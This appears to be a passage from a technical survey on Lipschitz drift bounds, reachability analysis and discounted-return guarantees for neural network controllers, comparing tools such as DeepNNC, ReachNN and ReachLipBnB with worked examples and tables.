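Their tool, DeepNNC, does not use this formula. It simulates the closed loop from selected starting states and estimates the constant from the differences between the final states. They compared the area of its computed sets with the area covered by 1,000 simulated runs and with the results of ReachNN\*, a faster successor to ReachNN. These are the results for four controllers with sigmoid activation functions:

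| Benchmark | Area from 1,000 runs | DeepNNC | ReachNN\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.30 | 7.8 | 145 |
| B2 | 5.7 | 12 | 114 |
| B5 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 98 |
| B6 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 142 |

On three of the benchmarks, DeepNNC's area is about twice the simulated one, and on B1 it is about 26 times as large. ReachNN\* computes a new set at every step, so its overestimates accumulate, and its areas are between 20 and 480 times the simulated ones. But DeepNNC's guarantee is weaker than Zhang and colleagues claim. Their proof requires the estimated constant to be at least as large as the true one, and a finite number of runs cannot ensure this, even though they multiply the estimate by a safety factor.

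Entesari and colleagues measured how a network's Lipschitz constant affects the amount of computation needed. They computed the reachable states of a double integrator over five steps, using a controller with hidden layers of 10 and 5 units. Their method splits the set of states into smaller boxes until the Lipschitz bound on each is accurate enough. With a tolerance of 0.01, the original controller required about 4,300 branches. A controller trained to have a smaller Lipschitz constant required about 1,500, although the running time fell only from 1.20 to 1.06 seconds. In this method, a large constant requires extra computation but need not make the final answer less accurate.

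These experiments concern the states that one controller can reach from a set of starting states, without a separate action error at each step, so they do not measure the drift bound itself. No published study appears to compare the growth-factor bound with the measured gap between an ideal and a disturbed run for a neural network controller. The two-unit vehicle controller allows this comparison, but it is much smaller than a practical network.

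### Limiting the constant during training

A designer can limit a policy's Lipschitz constant during training. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, so the product of the norms is 1, and a fixed multiplier can then set a different limit. The LipsNet network module also constrains the constant.

Cheng and colleagues argue that these restrictions make policies smoother but often prevent them from fitting the data well, which worsens control. They say the restrictions can also slow the network when it runs. They are arguing for their own alternative, so their claims are not neutral evidence. Al Makdah and colleagues saw the same poor fit when they capped their policy's Lipschitz constant too low for it to copy the expert.

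Huang and colleagues used a penalty, which is less strict than a fixed limit. It mainly reduces how much each weight matrix stretches inputs in the direction it stretches most, and leaves other directions largely unchanged. This may be why their second network could still copy the first.

Other penalties can increase the Lipschitz constant. In one experiment by Jordan and Dimakis, penalising the squares of the weights led to a larger constant than training without a penalty. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to increase the network's error, reduced the constant more than the other methods they tried. A designer should therefore compute the constant after training rather than assume that a penalty has lowered it.

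A smaller constant can also improve the bound while making the real drift worse. Take two of the earlier policies for the pole ($L_x = 1.2$, $B = 0.5$), with an action error of 0.1 at every step:

| Policy | Composed $L$ | Bound after 50 steps | True worst drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.6x$ | 1.5 | 64,000,000° | 0.50° |
| $-0.2x$ | 1.3 | 83,000° | 58° |

The weaker policy, which fails to stabilise the pole, has a bound nearly 800 times smaller than the stronger policy's. A sensor error of a sixth of a degree changes its command by only 0.033, compared with 0.1 for the stronger policy, but it can still drift by 19 degrees. The pole is stable only if the policy constant is above 0.4, so any limit on that constant in training must be higher than 0.4.

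## Tighter bounds from the same recursion

The growth factor uses one constant for every step, direction and state. An engineer who knows more about the closed loop can keep the recursion but replace that constant with tighter estimates. The simplest improvement uses a separate constant for each step, and the most detailed computes a set containing every state the system can reach.

### A separate constant for each step

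Let $L_t$ be a Lipschitz constant for step $t$ that is valid wherever the two runs could be at that time. The recursion becomes $e_{t+1} \le L_t e_t + B\delta$, and adding up the steps gives

$$e_H \le B\delta\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\ \prod_{j=k+1}^{H-1} L_j.$$

As before, each error is multiplied only by the constants of later steps, so the product for the last error counts as 1.

Suppose a walking robot's closed loop shrinks gaps by a factor of 0.9 at every step except step 10, when a foot hits the ground and the gap grows fivefold. With $B\delta = 0.01$ and a single constant of 5 for all steps, the bound after 50 steps is about $2\times10^{32}$. With a separate constant for each step, the bound is 0.065 before the impact and 0.336 after it. By step 50 it falls to 0.104, because 39 steps at 0.9 have removed nearly all of the jump. If the impact came at the last step instead, the bound would end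 at 0.507. An engineer should therefore compare the bound with the safety margin at every step, since the largest drift may occur in the middle of the run.

Like the earlier local constants, $L_t$ only has to hold for states within the step-$t$ drift bound of the ideal state. It also only has to compare those states with the ideal one, not with each other. For example, suppose the closed-loop map is $0.5x + x^2$ and the ideal state stays at zero. Within 0.2 of zero, the slope reaches 0.9, but each step multiplies the distance from zero by at most 0.7.

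### Several steps taken together

Multiplying the constants of single steps can still overestimate the growth, because successive steps may stretch different directions. Let $\Lambda_m$ be the Lipschitz constant of $m$ steps of the closed loop taken as one map. It is at most $L^m$ and can be far smaller.

To use these constants, imagine a series of runs between the ideal run and the disturbed one. Run $k$ takes the erring actions for the first $k$ steps and the intended actions afterwards, so run 0 is the ideal run and run $H$ is the disturbed run. Runs $k$ and $k+1$ are identical up to step $k$, where one erring action separates them by at most $B\delta$. Both then follow the closed loop for the remaining $H-k-1$ steps, so they end at most $B\delta\,\Lambda_{H-k-1}$ apart. Adding these gaps gives

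$$e_H \le B\delta\,(1 + \Lambda_1 + \Lambda_2 + \dots + \Lambda_{H-1}).$$

For the double integrator with feedback, the single-step constant in the Euclidean norm is 1.0001, which gave a bound of $10\,\delta$ after 100 steps. But $\Lambda_{10}$ is about 0.90, $\Lambda_{20}$ is 0.55 and $\Lambda_{30}$ is 0.23. The sum over 100 steps is 23.6, so the drift is at most $2.4\,\delta$. This is slightly tighter than the $2.7\,\delta$ from the weighted norm, and it doesn't require finding such a norm.

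It isn't necessary to compute $\Lambda_m$ for the whole run. If $\Lambda_m$ is below 1 for some $m$, then the drift stays below

$$B\delta\,\frac{1 + \Lambda_1 + \dots + \Lambda_{m-1}}{1 - \Lambda_m}$$

forever. With $m = 20$, this gives the vehicle a permanent limit of $3.8\,\delta$, while the single-step constant gives no limit at all.

For a neural network controller, this information takes a lot of computation to obtain. A 20-step map contains 20 copies of the network, so a method such as LipSDP has to solve a much larger problem.

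### One bound per coordinate

Instead of using a norm, we can bound the gap in each coordinate separately. Let $P$ be a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the largest effect, per unit, that a gap in coordinate $j$ can have on coordinate $i$ after one step. All entries are non-negative. If an action error moves coordinate $i$ by at most $b_i\delta$, the vector $v_t$ of coordinate gaps satisfies

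$$v_{t+1} \le P v_t + b\,\delta,$$

where the inequality holds in every coordinate.

In the earlier example with rows $(0.9, 1)$ and $(0, 0.9)$, errors of size $d$ enter the second coordinate. This method bounds the gap there by $d/0.1 = 10d$. That gap feeds into the first coordinate, whose gap is then at most $10d/0.1 = 100d$. The gap in the first coordinate reaches exactly this value, while the best weighted norm in the earlier table gave a bound of $206d$.

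This bound is loose for the double integrator. When the vehicle is too far to the right, the controller pushes it left, which appears in the closed-loop matrix as the entry $-0.1$. The matrix $P$ has $+0.1$ instead, as if the controller pushed the vehicle farther right. The largest eigenvalue of $P$ is 1.043, so the bound grows by about 4% per step and allows a position error of $65\,\delta$ after 100 steps, compared with $10\,\delta$ for the ordinary Euclidean bound.

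### The one-sided constant

In continuous time, the bound from the velocity's ordinary Lipschitz constant can grow even when all gaps shrink, as we saw for $dx/dt = -x$. For $dx/dt = -10x$, this constant is 10, so the bound grows like $e^{10t}$. The one-sided Lipschitz constant, also called the logarithmic norm for a linear system, measures the rate at which the gap can grow. Here it is $-10$, and gaps shrink like $e^{-10t}$.

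Using the one-sided constant $c$ as the rate in the earlier continuous-time bound, and adding an initial gap $e(0)$, gives

$$e(t) \le e^{ct}e(0) + b\delta\,\frac{e^{ct}-1}{c}.$$

If $c$ is positive, both terms can grow exponentially. If $c$ is zero, the initial gap remains and the errors add at most $b\delta t$. If $c$ is negative, the initial gap decays toward zero and the errors add at most $b\delta/|c|$. For $dx/dt = -10x$ with $b\delta = 0.1$ and no initial gap, the drift bound after one second is 220 with the ordinary constant and 0.01 with the one-sided constant.

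In their work on partitioning, Harapanahalli and colleagues prove a bound of this form for boxes that contain the reachable states of a network-controlled system. The box's initial size replaces the initial gap, and the error term includes the inaccuracy of the bounds on the network. When $c$ is negative, the effect of the initial size fades, but that of the inaccurate network bounds remains. The proof assumes that the network updates its action continuously, although the controllers in their vehicle tests update it every quarter of a second.

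The sign of $c$ can depend on the norm. For the maximum norm, $c$ is the largest row sum of the matrix, with absolute values taken everywhere except on the diagonal. If the double integrator's policy acts continuously, the first row is $(0, 1)$, because position changes at a rate equal to velocity. So $c$ is at least 1, even though the system is stable. Rescaling position and velocity can lower $c$ to 0.5 at best, and can't make it negative because the first diagonal entry is zero.

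### Why boxes grow while the true set shrinks

A reachable set contains every state the system could be in at a given time. If we start from a single state and treat the action error as an unknown disturbance of size at most $\delta$, the drift is at most the distance from the ideal state to the farthest point of the set.

Exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so most tools enclose them in simpler shapes. The enclosure adds states the system cannot reach, and the next step carries them forward too. This is called the wrapping effect.

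Suppose the possible states form a square with horizontal and vertical sides, and the closed loop rotates it by 45 degrees at each step without changing its size. The smallest upright box around the rotated square has sides $\sqrt2$ times as long. The next step rotates that whole box, including its empty corners, so the box around it is larger by the same factor. After 20 steps, the box's sides are 1,024 times as long as the original square's, but the true set is still a square of the original size.

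The box can grow even when the system is stable. If each step also multiplies distances by 0.8, the true set is about 1% of its original width after 20 steps. The box's sides grow by a factor of $0.8\sqrt2 \approx 1.13$ per step, so they end up nearly 12 times as long.

For a linear system, the widths of axis-aligned boxes evolve according to the matrix $P$ from the coordinate-wise bound. The double integrator's box therefore eventually grows by 4.3% per step, while its true set shrinks by 7.5%. The boxes shrink too if they are aligned with coordinates in which the closed loop only rotates and shrinks the state, because each width is then multiplied by $0.9225 + 0.0632 \approx 0.986$ per step. These boxes are parallelograms in the original coordinates.

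Another option is to cut the set into smaller boxes and follow each one separately. In the 45-degree example, halving the width of every box delays the growth by about 5.6 steps but requires four times as many boxes. In six dimensions, it would require 64 times as many. Merging the boxes into one upright box after every step would lose the benefit in this example, because the merged box would again have to contain the whole rotated set.

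### Splitting the set with Lipschitz bounds

ReachLipBnB, the method of Entesari and colleagues, encloses the reachable set in a possibly tilted rectangle at each step. To place one side, it has to find how far the next state can go in one direction.

It first computes a Lipschitz constant $L_c$ for the next state's coordinate in that direction, using a version of LipSDP that includes the dynamics. It then evaluates the closed loop at the centre of the current rectangle. Every state in the rectangle is within half a diagonal of the centre, so the coordinate differs from its value at the centre by at most $L_c$ times half the diagonal. For example, if the value at the centre is 3, $L_c$ is 2 and the diagonal is 1, the coordinate is at least 2.

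If this bound is too loose, the method splits the rectangle along its longest side and repeats the calculation on each piece. The same constant holds on every piece, so each one needs only a new evaluation at its centre. The method discards pieces that cannot contain the extreme value and stops when the remaining uncertainty is below a chosen tolerance.

The method chooses the rectangle's tilt by simulating some runs and finding the directions in which their states vary most. If those runs are unrepresentative, the rectangle may fit poorly, but the enclosure is still valid because the Lipschitz bounds determine where the sides go.

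In the five-step double integrator test described earlier, which uses one-second steps and a network trained to copy model predictive control, the method took 0.99 seconds with a tolerance of 0.1 and 1.52 seconds with a tolerance of 0.001. Two earlier methods, ReachLP and ReachSDP, took 0.89 and 2.01 seconds. Looking one split ahead before deciding which pieces to keep roughly halved the number of branches, but the extra work made the method slower overall. Another test followed a quadrotor with six state variables for 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, and the paper shows the computed sets for it but gives no running time.

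### Interval bounds and adaptive partitioning

Interval methods keep axis-aligned boxes because they are easy to compute. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, track the lower and upper limits of every coordinate in continuous time. They bound how fast the right-hand face of a box can move by considering only the states on that face. The coordinate that defines the face is fixed there, so stabilising feedback within that coordinate keeps its sign, as it does in the one-sided constant.

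They compare three ways of applying bounds from CROWN, a program that bounds a network's output above and below by linear functions of its input. The simplest uses the network's range over the whole box for every face. A hybrid version computes linear bounds once for the box but evaluates them separately on each face. A local version recomputes the bounds for each face. For ReLU networks, the local version's boxes are never larger than the hybrid's, which are never larger than the simplest version's. On a vehicle with four state variables, the hybrid and local boxes were nearly the same size and much smaller than the others. The hybrid version is the better choice there because it was much faster than the local one.

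For linear dynamics, Jafarpour and colleagues tighten the bounds further by adding the network's effect to that of the dynamics before separating positive and negative entries. Opposing effects can then cancel, as they do when a bound uses the closed loop's own constant instead of the composed one.

Their method divides the set into smaller boxes at each control step, then draws one box around all the results before dividing again. This tightens the bounds on the network but keeps much of the wrapping effect. Harapanahalli and colleagues keep the pieces separate and split them only when needed. They simulate the first part of a control interval, often a tenth, and use the box's growth so far to estimate its width at the end. If the estimated width is too large, they return to the start of the interval and split the box in half along every coordinate. The smaller boxes can reuse the original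 box's network bounds, which avoids most of the computation.

In a test on the same vehicle model over 1.25 seconds, or five control steps, splitting the initial set evenly took 4.27 seconds of computation and gave a final box with a volume of 0.803. Adaptive splitting took 3.33 seconds and gave a volume of 0.787. With a looser width limit, the time fell to 2.64 seconds, but the volume rose to 0.986.

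They also ran several methods on the five-step double integrator, each with a fast and an accurate setting. The initial set had an area of 0.25. These are the areas of the final sets:

| Method | Fast: time | Fast: area | Accurate: time | Accurate: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive interval splitting | 0.08 s | 0.10 | 0.83 s | 0.0075 |
| Even interval splitting | 0.26 s | 0.15 | 1.47 s | 0.0090 |
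| ReachLP, even splitting | 0.21 s | 0.15 | 3.15 s | 0.010 |
| ReachLP, splitting guided by simulations | 0.91 s | 0.53 | 2.16 s | 0.088 |
| ReachLipBnB | 0.96 s | 0.54 | 3.68 s | 0.012 |

With the fast settings, two methods returned sets with more than twice the initial area, although the accurate settings show that the true set has shrunk to less than a twentieth of that area. Adaptive splitting did best at both settings. However, its developers ran the comparison and chose the settings, and five steps are too few to show how the methods behave over long runs.

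### Polynomials instead of boxes

A box records the range of the network's actions but not which state leads to which action. Huang and colleagues keep this link in ReachNN with their polynomial approximation $p(x)$, whose error limit $\bar\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$|\pi(x) - p(x)| \le \bar\varepsilon$$

for every state in the current set. A program called Flow\* then moves the set forward, using polynomials that keep track of how later states depend on the initial one. Adding $\delta$ to $\bar\varepsilon$ would also cover action errors.

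ReachNN uses Bernstein polynomials, which are weighted averages of the network's outputs on a grid. For a network with Lipschitz constant $L_\pi$, a classical theorem limits the error to

$$\frac{L_\pi}{2}\,w\,\sqrt{\frac1{d_1} + \dots + \frac1{d_m}},$$

where $w$ is the longest side of the box and $d_j$ is the polynomial's degree in variable $j$. This limit is too pessimistic to use alone. With $L_\pi = 10$, two variables and a box of width 0.1, an error of 0.01 would need degree 5,000 in each variable.

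Huang and colleagues therefore divide the box into small cells and measure the error at the centre of each. The Lipschitz constant bounds how much the error can change between a cell's centre and its edge. In the same example, keeping this bound below 0.01 requires about 20,000 cells, but the polynomial can have a low degree if it fits well at the centres.

They tested ReachNN on six nonlinear systems with two to four state variables, each with four different controllers. The task was to prove that every run from a small initial set reaches a target region, after 5 to 60 control steps. Sherlock, an earlier tool, accepts only ReLU networks, and Verisig accepts only sigmoid and tanh networks:

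| Controllers | ReachNN: proved | ReachNN: time | Other tool: proved | Other tool: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ReLU | 6 | 128–7,842 s | Sherlock: 6 | 3–139 s |
| 12 sigmoid or tanh | 6 | 244–1,481 s | Verisig: 6 | 7–35 s |
| 6 with mixed activations | 4 | 108–10,032 s | – | – |

The times cover only successful proofs, so they leave out a failed ReachNN run that took nine hours. ReachNN was much slower than the specialised tools, mainly because it has to sample many points, but it was the only one that could handle mixed activations. ReachNN and Verisig each proved two cases that the other could not.

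One of the mixed controllers allows a direct comparison between ReachNN and plain interval bounds. Its system obeys $dx_1/dt = x_2$ and $dx_2/dt = ux_2^2 - x_1$, so its states rotate around the origin when $u = 0$. The interval boxes grew uncontrollably within about 25 steps, while ReachNN's sets stayed tight enough to prove that the system reaches the target at step 35.

### Starting again from the initial set

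For each time of interest, DeepNNC, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, searches the initial set for the starting states that lead to the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. It does not pass enclosures from one step to the next, so an overestimate at one time does not affect the result at a later time.

With one initial variable, DeepNNC simulates the system from both ends of an interval and uses a Lipschitz constant for the whole run to bound the final values in between. Suppose the final values at the two ends are 3 and 4, the interval has length 1 and the constant is 5. The smallest possible final value is then 1, and it could occur only at a distance of 0.4 from the end with value 3. DeepNNC simulates the system from that point next and repeats the calculation on the two shorter intervals.

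With several variables, DeepNNC nests these searches, so the number of simulated runs can grow quickly. If each search needed 20 points, four variables would require 160,000 runs. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that DeepNNC was on average 768 times faster than ReachNN\*, 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0 and 37 times faster than Sherlock. These speeds are not fully comparable, because DeepNNC relies on estimated Lipschitz constants and so gives a weaker guarantee.

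## Discounted returns and finite horizons

Engineers who train controllers by trial and error usually judge them by the discounted return, not by how far the state drifts. The controller earns a reward $r(x_t)$ at each step, and the return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,r(x_t) = r(x_0)+\gamma\,r(x_1)+\gamma^2\,r(x_2)+\dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward 100 steps ahead only 0.003% as much. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite, and many learning algorithms rely on it to converge. But it also allows a controller to lose very little return while its state drifts far from the ideal run.

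### Adding up the drift

Suppose the reward has Lipschitz constant 1, so two states a distance $e$ apart earn rewards that differ by at most $e$. The returns of the ideal and disturbed runs then differ by at most $\sum\gamma^t e_t$. Inserting the drift bound gives two geometric series:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t B\delta\,\frac{L^t-1}{L-1} = \frac{B\delta}{L-1}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma L}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right) = \frac{B\delta\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L)}.$$

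The first series sums powers of $\gamma L$, so the result holds only if $\gamma L < 1$. The final formula also holds for $L = 1$. For a reward with Lipschitz constant $L_r$, the bound is $L_r$ times as large.

At each step after an action error, its effect can grow by a factor of $L$ while its weight shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$. The total effect of that error is therefore at most $B\delta/(1-\gamma L)$ times the weight of the step where it first appears. There is a new error at every step, and these weights add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which gives the other factor in the bound.

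For the scalar system with $L = 1.05$, $B = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the infinite sum is about $164\,\delta$. The drift at step 100 is about $2{,}610\,\delta$, but its discount weight is about 0.00003, so it adds only $0.07\,\delta$. All the steps from 100 onwards add about $1.3\,\delta$ in total, although the drift grows without limit. The largest contribution comes from step 13, when the drift is only about $18\,\delta$.

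With $\delta = 0.01$, the disturbed run loses at most 1.64 in return. The discount weights add up to 10, so a loss of 1.64 corresponds to a weighted average drift of 0.16, although the drift reaches 26 by step 100.

### The same formula for learned models

Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound of this form for a learned model of a machine. They compare the return of one policy on the machine with its return in the model. For deterministic dynamics, and a policy whose random noise (if any) is the same in every state, the difference is at most

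$$(1+L_\pi)\,L_r\,\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma\eta)}.$$

The model's one-step error $\varepsilon$ replaces $B\delta$. It is an average over the states the machine visits, with the same discount weights as the return, whereas $\delta$ is a maximum. The factor $1 + L_\pi$ appears because the reward also depends on the action, which changes with the state. The constant $\eta$ is the composed bound $L_x + BL_\pi$ for the learned model. This is an ideal-run bound because the error comes from the machine's runs and the constant comes from the model.

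The composed bound makes the condition $\gamma\eta < 1$ stricter than necessary. For the double integrator with feedback, it gives $\eta = 1.232$, so $\gamma$ would have to be below 0.81. With the closed loop's own constant of 1.0001, almost any discount factor would satisfy the condition.

Fan and Ramadge use a similar vehicle to show that some realistic systems do satisfy the condition. As the control period shrinks, $\eta$ approaches 1, so $\gamma\eta$ eventually falls below 1. However, this argument keeps $\gamma$ fixed per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward loses about two thirds of its weight in 100 steps, which is ten seconds with a control period of 0.1 seconds but only one second with a period of 0.01 seconds. If the weight instead falls at a fixed rate $a$ per second and gaps grow at a rate $\lambda$, then $\gamma L = e^{(\lambda-a)h}$ for a control period $h$, which is below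 1 exactly when $\lambda < a$, however short the period is.

Their other way to satisfy the condition is to simulate only short runs from states the real machine has visited, with a smaller discount factor in the simulation. The comparison then restarts from a real state before the model's errors can grow much. In the experiments they cite, these runs started at two steps and sometimes grew to 16 or 26.

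If $\gamma\eta$ is 1 or more, Fan and Ramadge still bound how much higher the return can be on the machine than in the model, but not how much lower. A policy could therefore do well in the model and badly on the machine, which is the more dangerous case. The bound also requires the model's $L_x$ to be below $1 + (1-\gamma)$, which is 1.01 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, treat the case of an imitator with small action errors. They work with the value function, which gives the discounted return as a function of the starting state (or of the starting state and first action). If the imitator's value function has Lipschitz constant $L_Q$, then the imitator's return is lower than the expert's by at most

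$$\frac{L_Q}{1-\gamma}\times\text{(average action error on the expert's runs)}.$$

The usual formula for $L_Q$ is $L_r/(1-\gamma L_p(1+L_\pi))$, where $L_p$ is a single Lipschitz constant for the dynamics in both the state and the action. Maran and colleagues consider the condition $\gamma L_p(1+L_\pi) < 1$ unrealistic in many cases. It requires heavy discounting, dynamics that bring any two states closer together under the same action, or a policy that barely reacts to the state.

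Part of this difficulty again comes from composing the constants. For the pole with $\pi(x) = -0.6x$, the formula applies only when $\gamma$ is below 0.52, even though the closed loop shrinks every gap. But if the closed loop stretches gaps, calculating $L$ more accurately does not help. Maran and colleagues show this with a system that has only one action. Each step multiplies the state by 1.15 and then clips it to between $-1$ and 1. The reward equals the state. With $\gamma = 0.75$, the value function has a slope of 7.27 at zero, which matches the formula. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\gamma L$ is 1.035 and the slope at zero is infinite.

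### When $\gamma L$ is 1 or more

The loss of return is finite even though the slope is infinite, because the state cannot leave the interval. The states of real machines are also bounded. If $D$ is the diameter of the state space, the largest distance between any two states, the drift never exceeds $D$, so we can use the drift bound until it reaches $D$ and use $D$ at every later step. Harder and Peitz prove their results this way for two runs from different starting states. We calculated the following figures ourselves for repeated action errors.

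Take the scalar system with $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and suppose its state space has diameter 10. The drift bound first exceeds 10 at step 81. From then on, the loss of return is at most

$$D\,(\gamma^{81}+\gamma^{82}+\dots) = \frac{10\,\gamma^{81}}{1-\gamma}.$$

For a reward with Lipschitz constant 1, the bounds are as follows:

| $\gamma$ | $\gamma L$ | Bound without the cap | Capped: steps 0–80 | Capped: step 81 onwards | Largest possible loss |
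|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.945 | 1.64 | 1.60 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 0.9975 | 76 | 10.7 | 3.1 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 1.0395 | infinite | 101 | 443 | 1,000 |

The drift is the same in all three rows, and from step 81 the two runs could be at opposite ends of the state space. That separation lowers the return by at most 0.02 when $\gamma = 0.9$, but accounts for most of the bound when $\gamma = 0.99$. The middle row shows that the cap is useful even when $\gamma L$ is slightly below 1.

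In the last row, a more precise controller lowers the total bound relatively little. Making $\delta$ a thousand times smaller delays the cap from step 81 to step 222 and reduces the bound only by a factor of four, from 544 to 135.

### Lipschitz and Hölder value functions

The factor of four follows from a general rule. A function $v$ is Hölder continuous with exponent $\beta$, where $0 < \beta \le 1$, if some constant $A$ satisfies

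$$|v(x)-v(y)| \le A\,\lVert x-y\rVert^{\beta}$$

for all $x$ and $y$. With $\beta = 1$, this is the Lipschitz condition. With $\beta = 0.5$, a hundredfold smaller gap between $x$ and $y$ makes the bound only ten times smaller. The square root is an example, since it is infinitely steep at zero but still continuous.

Harder and Peitz prove that the value function of a system with a bounded state space and a Lipschitz reward is always Hölder continuous. The exponent depends on how $L$ compares with $1/\gamma$:

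- If $L < 1/\gamma$, the value function is Lipschitz, with constant $L_r/(1-\gamma L)$.
- If $L = 1/\gamma$, every exponent below 1 works, but $A$ grows without limit as the exponent approaches 1.
- If $L > 1/\gamma$, the exponent is $\ln(1/\gamma)/\ln L$.

The same rule covers random systems if $L$ is the Lipschitz constant in expectation.

To see where the last exponent comes from, suppose two runs start a distance $d$ apart. The gap can reach $D$ after $\ln(D/d)/\ln L$ steps. Halving $d$ delays this by $\ln 2/\ln L$ steps. During that delay the discount weight falls by a factor of $2^{\ln(1/\gamma)/\ln L}$, so the loss after the gap reaches $D$ falls by the same factor.

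For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 1.05$, the exponent is about 0.21. With $D = 10$ and a reward constant of 1, Harder and Peitz's formula gives an upper bound of 303 on the difference in returns between two starting states 0.01 apart. If the states are only 0.00001 apart, the bound is still 73.

They also show that this bound cannot be improved in continuous time for a linear reward, using a system that moves from $x$ to

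$$\min\{D,\ L^t x\}$$

after time $t$. This is much like the example of Maran and colleagues. A run that starts at zero stays there. A run that starts a distance $d$ away separates from it at the greatest rate that $L$ allows, reaches $D$ and remains there. The gap equals its upper limit at every moment, so the difference in return equals the bound.

The discrete-time example uses the map $x \mapsto x^L$ on the interval from 0 to 1. A state of exactly 1 never changes, while every smaller state falls toward 0. With $L = 1.5$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward equal to the state, a run starting at 1 has a return of 100, while a run starting at 0.999 has a return of only about 15 because its state falls below one half within 17 steps.

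The value function in that example is steep at only one point, but a value function can also be rough everywhere. The logistic map sends $x$ to $4x(1-x)$, again on the interval from 0 to 1. Harder and Peitz cite a proof that, with a reward equal to the state and $\gamma$ of at least one half, the value function is not differentiable at any point. The map folds the interval in two and stretches it at every step. Over a long run, a small gap between two states roughly doubles per step until it is as large as the interval allows, so a gap of one millionth grows to that size in about 20 steps. Two nearby starting states therefore soon earn unrelated rewards, however small the gap between them.

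Adding a little Gaussian noise to the state at every step makes the value function differentiable, since it then averages returns over many nearby runs. Individual runs can still separate.

### Rough policy landscapes

A learning algorithm improves a policy by changing its parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a network. Each change alters the policy's actions at nearly every state, so it acts like a repeated action error. In *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) study how smoothly the discounted return depends on $\theta$.

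They measure how fast gaps grow with the maximal Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, the fastest long-run rate at which a very small gap grows. After $t$ steps, the gap has grown by a factor of about $e^{\lambda t}$, so $e^\lambda$ plays the role of $L$. But $e^\lambda$ describes growth along an actual run, while $L$ describes the worst single step. If $\lambda$ is greater than $\ln(1/\gamma)$, they prove that the return is Hölder continuous in $\theta$ with exponent $\ln(1/\gamma)/\lambda$, the same exponent as for starting states.

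The theorem gives a lower bound on the smoothness of the return, but it does not prove that the return is rough. As Wang and colleagues point out, a constant reward always gives a smooth return, even if the dynamics are chaotic. Their examples show that the return can be rough. In one example, the policy is random but its noise shrinks to zero along with the parameter, and the exponent is no better than for a deterministic policy, so noise improves the exponent only if it does not vanish.

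One simulation study randomly changed the parameters of small network policies and measured how quickly the variance of the return fell as the changes got smaller. For a smooth return, the variance scales with the square of the change size (a power of 2). With $\gamma = 0.9$, an inverted pendulum gave a power of 1.98. The acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, gave a Hölder exponent of about 0.43. The study also moved the parameters of a one-legged hopping robot's policy along a straight line. The return changed almost linearly for $\gamma = 0.8$, unevenly for 0.9 and erratically for 0.99.

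These experiments added up only the first 1,000 rewards. Wang and colleagues note that a finite sum is smooth, and so not truly fractal, if the dynamics are differentiable. But it can be so steep that the difference doesn't matter in practice. With $L = 1.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the sum of $(\gamma L)^t$ over 1,000 steps is about $1.7\times10^{18}$. A learning algorithm that follows the slope could make progress only with extremely small steps.

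A smaller $\gamma$ therefore makes the return smoother and easier to optimise because it gives less weight to the later steps, where the drift is largest.

### Staying out of a region for $H$ steps

Suppose the state must not enter a given region within $H$ steps. As with the obstacle margin earlier, the disturbed run is guaranteed to stay out if the drift bound never exceeds the ideal run's smallest distance from the region. This condition does not involve $\gamma$. A collision at step 90 is as bad as one at step 5, and many safe steps cannot make up for a single unsafe one. A discounted sum, however, gives the later collision less weight and lets safe steps offset it.

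It can even rank two controllers in the wrong order. Suppose the reward is minus the distance from the ideal run, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Under the first controller, the system behaves like the scalar system with $L = 1.05$ and $B\delta = 0.01$. Under the second, $L = 0$ and $B\delta = 0.2$, so each step erases the old gap and adds a new one of 0.2. The first controller ranks higher because it loses 1.64 in return, while the second loses 1.8. But if there is a wall at a distance of 1, the first hits it at step 37, while the second stays at a distance of 0.2. For any $\gamma$ above 0.905, the ranking is correct.

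If the discounted sum is at most $G$, then no single term can exceed $G$, so the drift at step $t$ is at most $G/\gamma^t$. In this example, that limit is about 62,000 at step 100, while the direct bound on the drift is 26.

Designers often add a large penalty for a collision. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of 100 reduces the return by 2 if the collision happens at step 37 and by 0.003 if it happens at step 100. The penalty also makes the reward jump at the edge of the region, so the reward is no longer Lipschitz and the bounds on the loss of return do not apply.

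In a random system, the requirement becomes a limit on the probability of entering the region at any time. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, call a policy safe if the whole run stays in a given set with probability at least $1-p$. Ordinary learning algorithms cannot easily optimise this probability, so they replace it with a discounted sum of the probabilities of being safe at each step:

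$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(x_t\text{ is safe}) \ge \frac{1-p}{1-\gamma}.$$

Every safe policy satisfies this condition, but so do some very unsafe ones. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p = 0.01$, every run could enter the forbidden region at step 44 and stay there forever.

Paternain and colleagues fix this by making the condition stricter, replacing $p$ on the right-hand side with $\gamma^T(1-\gamma)\,p$ to guarantee safety up to step $T$. The discounted sum of the probabilities of being unsafe is then at most $\gamma^T p$. Each step up to $T$ has a weight of at least $\gamma^T$, so the unsafe probabilities for these steps add up to at most $p$. The probability of being unsafe at one or more of them is no greater than this sum, so it is also at most $p$.

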